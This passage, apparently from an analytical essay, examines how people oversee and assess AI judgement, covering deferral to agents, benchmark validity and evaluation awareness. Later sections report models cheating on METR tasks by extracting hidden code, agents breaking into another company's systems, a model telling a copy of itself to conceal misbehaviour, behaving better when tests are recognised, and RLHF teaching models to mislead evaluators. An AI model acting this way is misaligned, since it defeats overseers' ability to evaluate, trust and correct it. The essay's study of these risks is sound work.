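A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so the average would have been about 50% if the agents had no influence. An average of 86% means that an option was chosen about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% when the agent favoured the alternative. The coin flip therefore changed the probability of a choice by about 72 percentage points.

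Some of the analysts probably had no opinion on a decision until the agent offered one, so they could follow it without changing their minds. But those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against their choice, according to Mediafax, compared with 6% when it agreed with them. 凤凰网 reports that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence.

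The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of the agents' influence, so a manager who asked how much they had relied on AI would have learned very little. Afterwards they remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% of those who answered the final survey rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Obozrevatel reports that the agents had about as much influence on people who considered the recommendation their own as on people who gave the agent most of the credit.

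None of this shows that the analysts made mistakes. The Italian technology site TecnoAndroid objects in *Studio Anthropic* that people who follow a persuasive and methodologically sensible argument haven't necessarily given up their intellectual independence. That is a fair point about individual analysts, since there is nothing wrong with agreeing when an agent makes a good case for measuring yield per hectare. But if the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would probably have measured yield per unit of cost and defended that choice just as well. The cooperative's board would have read a reasoned case for one option without learning that a coin toss had helped to pick it.

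The agents had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points (*p* = 0.069), so a difference this large could have arisen by chance. TecnoAndroid reports a *p*-value of 0.037 before the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics, and says both tests were one-sided, meaning they covered an effect in only one direction, which makes statistical significance easier to reach.

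By the time the analysts had a number to compare with the board's threshold, the agents had already influenced how they calculated it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service using only the agents' randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

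The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences to measure their effect, and they warn that the influence may be weaker in everyday work. But everyday work could be worse in one respect, because a popular model may favour the same option for everybody, whereas the study used a coin flip to assign analysts to agents with different preferences. If three analysts each follow such a model 86% of the time, all three will make the same choice in about 64% of cases, compared with 25% if each chose between two options at random. A reader of their three reports could mistake this for independent agreement.

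Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. Six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used one. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes rather than 65. The comparison can't show that the agent prevented errors, because these 11 had less experience on average and chose their own group, but it may well have. If it did, an employer might reasonably accept some deferral to the agent on defensible choices in return for fewer serious mistakes.

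### Why explanations often fail

Cabitza (2024) cites findings that explanations can increase overreliance on AI advice. An explanation can help a doctor reject bad advice by letting her look for the flaw in it. But if explanations make both good and bad advice more convincing, she will accept more of both without getting better at telling them apart.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether 457 clinicians could recognize unsound AI advice. The clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays, and were right 73% of the time without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a statistically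 significant improvement. Some heat maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have warned the clinicians that something was wrong with the model.

Written reasons may be even harder to resist. In a field experiment reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Jacqueline Lane and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 early-stage innovation proposals. Some had no AI, others saw only an AI recommendation, and others saw a recommendation with written reasons. Screeners with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without it, especially when it recommended rejection.

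Both kinds of AI help improved the screening, judged against in-depth evaluations by experts. Adding written reasons made screeners follow the AI's advice more often but didn't improve their decisions further, and it may have led them to reject more of the promising proposals. The screeners were working quickly. People with more time for each proposal might make better use of the reasons, but funders usually introduce AI screening because they are short of time.

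Explanations help people notice wrong advice when they make it easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), where an AI suggested which exit a maze led to. Solving a difficult maze takes a long time, but checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is much quicker. People relied less on wrong suggestions when the explanation saved them this work. In an easy maze the explanation made little difference, because people could check the answer just as quickly without it.

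Some medical advice is easier to check than other advice. If a system recommends an urgent operation because a scan shows gas outside the bowel, it can open the scan at the right image for the surgeon to check. But if it recommends waiting because the risks of operating outweigh the benefits, she has no such image to check and would have to weigh the risks and benefits herself, which is the work she wanted help with.

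### Judging first, warnings and incentives

A simple remedy for overreliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people stop and think. These measures reduced overreliance compared with only showing explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

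Having people make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice can also replace the problem of accepting bad advice with that of rejecting good advice. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who initially disagreed with the AI mostly kept their own answer, even when the AI was right. The AI was right more often than it was wrong in these disagreements, so keeping their own answers caused more errors than it prevented.

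The analysts in Anthropic's trial held to their views less firmly, giving up a position 60% of the time when the agent opposed it. Their agent argued its case and did much of the work, while the AI in Berger and colleagues' main comparison gave only a classification or a probability. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest having agents ask for the user's position first, or present the strongest arguments for both sides. The researchers have not yet shown that either change reduces deferral. Recording a first opinion would at least let an employer see how often people abandon it.

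An AI can also show how confident it is. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and AI advice with confidence scores. Well-calibrated scores improved the accuracy of their decisions by 20% (95% confidence interval: 18% to 23%). Such scores help people see which advice to doubt. Suppose an AI gives a doctor 80 answers with 90% confidence and 20 with 40% confidence, and is right at those rates. It is right in 72 + 8 = 80 cases. If the doctor accepts the confident answers and works out the other 20 cases herself, with her usual 60% accuracy, the total rises to 84. She gains nothing if those 20 cases are also harder for her and her accuracy on them drops to 40%, and badly calibrated scores could lead her to work out the wrong cases herself.

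*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, by Vicente and Matute, reports three experiments, set in a medical context, in which warning people about errors made them less likely to adopt an AI's biases. Stressing the risk of error did more than giving the same figure as a rate of accuracy. But a warning that makes people doubt good and bad advice equally would only move the doctor to the second row of the first table. The best warning would list the kinds of advice that tend to be wrong.

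Paying people for right answers and penalizing wrong ones has a small effect. In three of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the second of these, the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question. Among people with access to AI, paid participants asked for its advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants. They got 16% right instead of 11%, and declined 8% instead of 2%. Paid participants without AI got 27% right and declined 41%.

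Under these rules, people with AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while those without it lost about half a cent. Doctors have much stronger reasons than 10 cents to avoid mistakes, but incentives only help people who already have some way to tell that advice is wrong, such as knowing part of the answer.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Instead of training people to judge advice better, a hospital could stop asking them to. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

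1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, the hospital adopts their answer.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

Let *p* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI. If their errors are independent and there are two possible answers, the tree is right with probability

*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*ap*

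The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong but both people are right. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong but the AI and the second person are right. If each person and the AI are right 80% of the time, the tree is right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority vote among three independent experts.

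When the AI is right 80% of the time, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only if the people are right more than two thirds of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, like the doctor working alone, the tree's accuracy falls to 74.4%.

Berger and colleagues calculated how the tree would have performed on their ten datasets, which contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. For each case, they took the AI's answer and every possible pair of people who had judged the case without AI. The tree did better than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was about 4.5 points.

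The tree gained by making better use of good advice, but it was worse at stopping bad advice. When the first person disagreed with an AI that was right, the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time, while people who received the advice directly accepted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong in a disagreement, the second person rejected its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice directly. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too, so it is too generous to assume that their errors are independent.

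The tree scored higher overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. A hospital would have to look at which cases make up the other 23%. If those are the cases where an error can be fatal, a higher overall score could come with more deaths.

The tree also did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two and worse in three. All three worse results came from spotting fake hotel reviews, a task people got right only 51% of the time on their own. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain advice, while the tree raised accuracy by 3 points.

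The tree's main drawback is that it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest letting junior staff judge first and having senior staff settle the ties. The tree improved accuracy over AI advice by 8 points among people of low skill and by 1.9 points among the most skilled. Part of this advantage may come from using two people, since the comparison was with one person who had advice.

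Nobody has shown that these gains would hold in a working hospital. The second people in the calculation judged the cases without knowing they were breaking a tie. In practice, a consultant would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might guess which of them had given which answer. The tree also works only for tasks where agreement is good evidence that an answer is right. The bowel patient's surgeon and the AI, for example, could both recommend an operation because both undervalue her wish to avoid one.

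### Losing the skill to disagree

All of these arrangements rely on people who can judge a case without AI. Doctors who always have its help may get worse at this. The best-known evidence that they do comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out growths during colonoscopies (*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). In the three months before the system arrived, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000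 colonoscopies.

Critics doubt that the AI was to blame. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of examinations, with and without AI, had nearly doubled from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. The study also didn't randomly assign patients to be examined with or without AI, so those examined without it may have had fewer growths to find. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

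The results with AI give another reason for doubt. With the system's help, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved alone a few months earlier, before it arrived. Either their skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the workload or the patients. The study can't separate these explanations, but a trial could if doctors were randomly assigned to work with or without the system and both groups were then tested without it.

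Alternatively, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less hard because they were used to the system pointing things out. Their patients would be no better off, but the remedy would be different. Attention might recover after a few days of working without AI, while a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

Even a moderate loss of skill would weaken the safeguards. If people's accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, the accuracy of the hybrid confirmation tree in the example above would fall from 89.6% to 82.6%, and most of its advantage over the AI would disappear. Berger and colleagues cite studies in which people benefited from using AI only intermittently, or from attempting a problem themselves before seeing the AI's answer. A hospital could have its doctors examine some patients without AI to keep the doctors in practice and detect any decline early. But if the AI finds growths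 that doctors miss, some of those patients will have growths that go undetected.

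## Why can test results mislead about judgement in use?

A hospital usually has to decide whether to buy an AI system before its surgeons have used it, so it relies on test results. Those results can be accurate and still poorly predict the advice the surgeons will get.

### What a test measures

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality its makers say it measures. Testers can't measure clinical judgement directly, as they can a patient's temperature, so they set a task and treat the score as evidence of judgement. A system that scores 95% on a medical licensing exam has shown that it can answer exam questions. How much this reveals about its clinical judgement depends on how far answering exam questions and making clinical decisions require the same abilities.

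In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare language models. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% included any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty, and 53% included evidence that the benchmark was valid.

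These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately (a chance-corrected score of 0.52). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published themselves.

GSM8K, one of the better benchmarks, is a set of school maths problems that its makers called useful for probing "informal reasoning". Bean and colleagues accept it as a test of school maths but want more evidence before anyone treats it as a test of logical reasoning. Models also did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because their training text included some of the originals.

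Testers can check construct validity by comparing tests with one another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two requirements: tests of the same ability should give similar results, and tests of different abilities should give less similar ones. In the simplest model, each score is

score = loading × ability + error

where the loading is how strongly the test depends on the ability. If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the errors are unrelated, two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 will have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. Suppose a hospital finds that correlation between two tests of surgical advice. If both tests correlate just as strongly with a vocabulary test, they may mostly be measuring how well a model reads.

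Comparing scores across tests can't detect a flaw that all the tests share. If every test gives the model a complete, well-written case, the scores may agree closely and still predict poorly how the model handles a patient who leaves things out.

### Letters or words

The form of the answer can also change a test score. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 clinician-written cases, each under 16 conditions. They reported that it under-triaged 52% of emergencies, directing patients to less urgent care than they needed.

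Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, dispute this result. In the original test, the system had to choose A, B, C or D and was not allowed to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave five leading models 17 cases and found that accuracy rose from 63.6% in an exam format to 70.1% when the models replied freely to messages written like a patient's.

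For one asthma emergency, changing only the answer format greatly changed some models' results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered option and in all 25 when it could use its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

The paper's title still claims too much. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself. AI models wrote their cases and graded the free-text replies, and about 30% of the answers to the patient-style messages were wrong. When they used the original study's prompts for an asthma emergency, GPT-5.2 got all 16 versions right, while Claude Opus got only 7.

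Multiple-choice questions can also inflate a model's score. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) cites research in which models beat physicians on questions about fictional medicine by exploiting superficial cues. Since the effect of the format varies by model and by case, testers can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment. They can at least present each case in several formats to see whether the score changes.

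### When patients do the asking

Testing an AI on messages written to sound like a patient is different from testing it with real patients. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

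Participants imagined that they were the patient. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each scenario directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

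The control group chose the right response about as often as the people who used AI, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone were much worse at choosing a response than at naming conditions, which left less room for users to do worse than the models. In choosing a response, the difference between Llama 3 alone and people using it was not statistically significant.

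In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, down from about 95% when they had the full scenario. People then often left that condition out of their final answers. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and people listed 1.33, of which 39% were correct. People were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the right suggestions, and listing fewer conditions gave them fewer chances to include a correct one.

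In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information. Small differences in wording also affected the advice people received. According to the Reuters story *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), one person described the "worst headache ever" and was correctly sent to hospital, while another with the same symptoms called the headache "terrible" and was told to lie down in a dark room.

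Neither of two tests run without real users predicted these failures. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the models sometimes scored above 80% where users scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people.

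The trial took place in autumn 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with current models. More recent tests without human users suggest that part of the problem remains. *PSEBench* (2026), which tests how models assess reports of patient safety incidents, found that leading models such as GPT-5.5 usually reached the right verdict but behaved inconsistently when they had to interact. Some open models scored as low as 36.5% at noticing missing information.

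Users who know some medicine may benefit much more from a language model than those who don't. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Students probably know better than most patients which details to mention and which suggestions to take seriously.

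*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy case that a medical test supplies. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study that the paper cites, the referral letter and history alone led doctors to their final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A test that gives the model a finished history therefore leaves out much of the work. The paper proposes testing whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plans.

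Bean, Payne and colleagues recommend trials with real users before any public release. Such trials measure judgement in use, but they are slow. By the time theirs was published in 2026, newer models had replaced the ones it tested.

### The software around the model

A language model needs other software to pass it information, carry out its actions and determine what it remembers. In a test, this software is called a harness. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, shows how much the harness can affect results.

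ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model on two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
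| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs at different effort levels. When both setups used high effort, the gap was even larger, at 45 points. Astra did better with no extra reasoning on the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

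Neither figure is the model's "real" score. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so it is better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with memory features its own developer designed.

People can easily draw the wrong conclusion if they compare scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits it made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown that Sol did much better when the software retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

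ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but a hospital still can't tell which score to expect from the product it buys. One hospital's software might give a model the patient's entire record, while another's might give it only the latest notes. Each hospital would have to test the model in the software its surgeons will use.

### Three ways to count cheating

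Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR, which ran the trial with programmers, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the model's 50% time horizon. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

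METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating raises the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops the attempts where it cheated (three out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Whether the model scores below, at or above 50% therefore depends on how the tester counts cheating.

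The time horizon magnifies such differences. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. If a model still succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, METR has to extend its curve well beyond them to estimate the task length at which success would fall to 50%. A figure of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, is therefore an extrapolation to tasks much longer than any METR set.

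None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure makes sense to someone who needs the work done as instructed, but a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, it lost all its data on several informative long tasks. A hospital would have the same difficulty scoring a diagnostic system that found the answers in discharge letters left in the test files by mistake.

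METR published all three estimates for Sol and considers none of them robust. Publishing all three prevents anyone from quietly choosing the most convenient figure, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest, so they are little help in deciding what to trust the model with. METR had to rely on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Better tests would have fewer loopholes and clearer rules. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

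### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Testers can measure it by mixing records of tests with records of real use and asking the model which are which. A model that does better than chance can tell them apart, but it may not do so unless asked. Testers can also search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, though they will miss any recognition the model doesn't write down.

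To find out whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, testers can remove the signs of a test and see what changes. It is hard to do this without changing something else as well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the exam format in the triage study was an obvious sign of a test but also restricted the answers, so their results can't show that any model behaved differently because it recognised a test.

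Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in a share *r* of real cases. It recognises a share *a* of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will then see it overstep in

*r*(1 − *a*)

of their tests. If *r* is 10% and *a* is 90%, they will see a rate of 1%, a tenth of the real one. More tests of the same kind won't correct the error. Three hundred tests without a failure would normally suggest a true rate below about 1%, but if the model recognised 270 of them, only the other 30 are informative, and they are compatible with a rate of about 10%.

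In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0% of the time. It also tells customers that they can delegate "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment".

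The fall from 48% to 0% is good evidence that Astra behaves better in that evaluation. It would also be good evidence about real use if Astra couldn't tell the evaluation from real use. But a model would score 0% whether it stayed within its limits everywhere or only in tests it could recognise.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR nevertheless found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection.

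METR argues that test behaviour alone can't separate a safer model from one that hides its faults better, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to do so. Companies can also monitor models in real use, where a model that takes the situation to be real won't be adjusting its behaviour for a test. This works only for behaviour that the monitors can detect, and reading the model's reasoning may help less if newer models write out as little of it as Astra sometimes does.

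### Good parts and a poor whole

Many tests break a task into parts that a program can check. An AI system can do well on every part and still make bad decisions about how to use them. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results as if they had been submitted to a leading conference.

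One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, additional computing power and web access. They didn't have the original papers, which were not yet public.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors gave the papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

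The main problems were decisions that no automatic check would have covered. The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own first approaches, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

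These agents would have scored very well on a benchmark that checked only whether each experiment's code ran. But the papers failed because the agents ran the wrong experiments, which that benchmark could not have detected.

AI developers sometimes avoid this problem by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers judge the whole paper without knowing who wrote it. But acceptance depends partly on luck. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will be accepted.

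Shadow evaluations are harder to game, since the graders have spent months on the same question, but they have other weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and some of the study's designers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues told the agents about the evaluation because they think hiding one from capable models is increasingly infeasible. Knowing about it may have affected the agents' behaviour.

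A repeat of one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures. That makes it less likely that one model or its software caused them, but two research questions are still very few. Each new question requires an unpublished paper and days of an expert's time, so this method can't replace benchmarks for routine testing.

The agents also had AI reviewers. Their own reviewer rejected every draft and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the serious ones among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell from the rejections whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

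## Can anyone check a judgement better than their own?

The researchers who rejected the AI agents' papers understood the questions better than the agents did. But a surgeon may soon have to assess advice from a system whose judgement is better than hers. When she and the system disagree, either could be wrong, and she can use only her own judgement to work out which.

Suppose a reviewer is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, an AI system is right in 90, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34 cases, and the system will be right in 27 of those. If she overrules it every time they disagree, she corrects 7 mistakes and introduces 27 new ones. Suppose a new version is right in 99 cases. It makes a tenth as many mistakes, but it agrees with her in about 70 cases rather than 66, so she would hardly notice the improvement.

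### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People can sometimes check an answer that they could not have found. Most people would take a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Machine-checked proofs are an extreme case, in which the author writes the proof in a formal language and a simple program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program needs no mathematical insight, so it can check a proof by an author far more capable than any human mathematician. People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended.

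Advice to operate on a frail patient doesn't break down into steps like these, because there is no fixed rule for weighing her frailty against the danger of waiting.

Noticing what advice leaves out is also harder than checking what it contains. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that, across eight designs, AI judges were good at detecting false additions to a clinical note but little better than chance at telling an intact note from one with a fact removed. Telling the judges to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. They improved somewhat when they had to search the note for each fact in the transcript of the visit. But this method needs a full record to check against, and there is no such record of everything an adviser should have considered before recommending surgery.

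### Training a model to win approval

If assessors can't reliably recognise good answers, training a model to please them may teach it to produce answers that only look good. Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people rate highly. Because human ratings are expensive, an automatic scorer that imitates those ratings usually gives the rewards.

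In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the story. In the other task, programming students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run their own tests on it.

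The evaluators approved more of the models' answers after the models were trained, although the answers were barely more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, scorer trained on ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
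| Story questions, scorer trained on general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two answers. The evaluators spent about as long on the answers as before, so they were not making less effort. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

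However, the experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic scorer was never given the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the scorer could reward only how an answer sounded.

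Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two story set-ups. They used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave both the model and the scorer the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they made the first two changes but kept the cut stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story seems to explain most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people.

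In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers defend the set-up as realistic. They say many companies also have to shorten long texts and human raters with little time can't check a long article for every answer.

The critique makes Wen and colleagues' results poor evidence about how ordinary RLHF affects questions with checkable answers, because developers can fix the problem by giving the scorer the story. For many high-stakes judgements, developers can't supply the missing information. A person who rates advice about surgery doesn't know what would have happened under the other option, so they are in much the same position as a scorer that has never seen the story.

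### Persuasion by volume

A system can learn to mislead its assessors by accident, but developers can also ask it to persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on opinions, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI or a human who argued for it.

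The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated chat, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and one with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

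The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it take as long to reply, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

People could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

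The participants were survey volunteers forming opinions on policy, so changing their minds wasn't necessarily a mistake. A surgeon with a patient's file and an hour to read it would probably catch more false claims. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But an assessor often has to decide on the same day. Limiting the system to its few most important claims would give her more time to check each one, and would remove much of the advantage the AI had in these conversations.

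### AI judges

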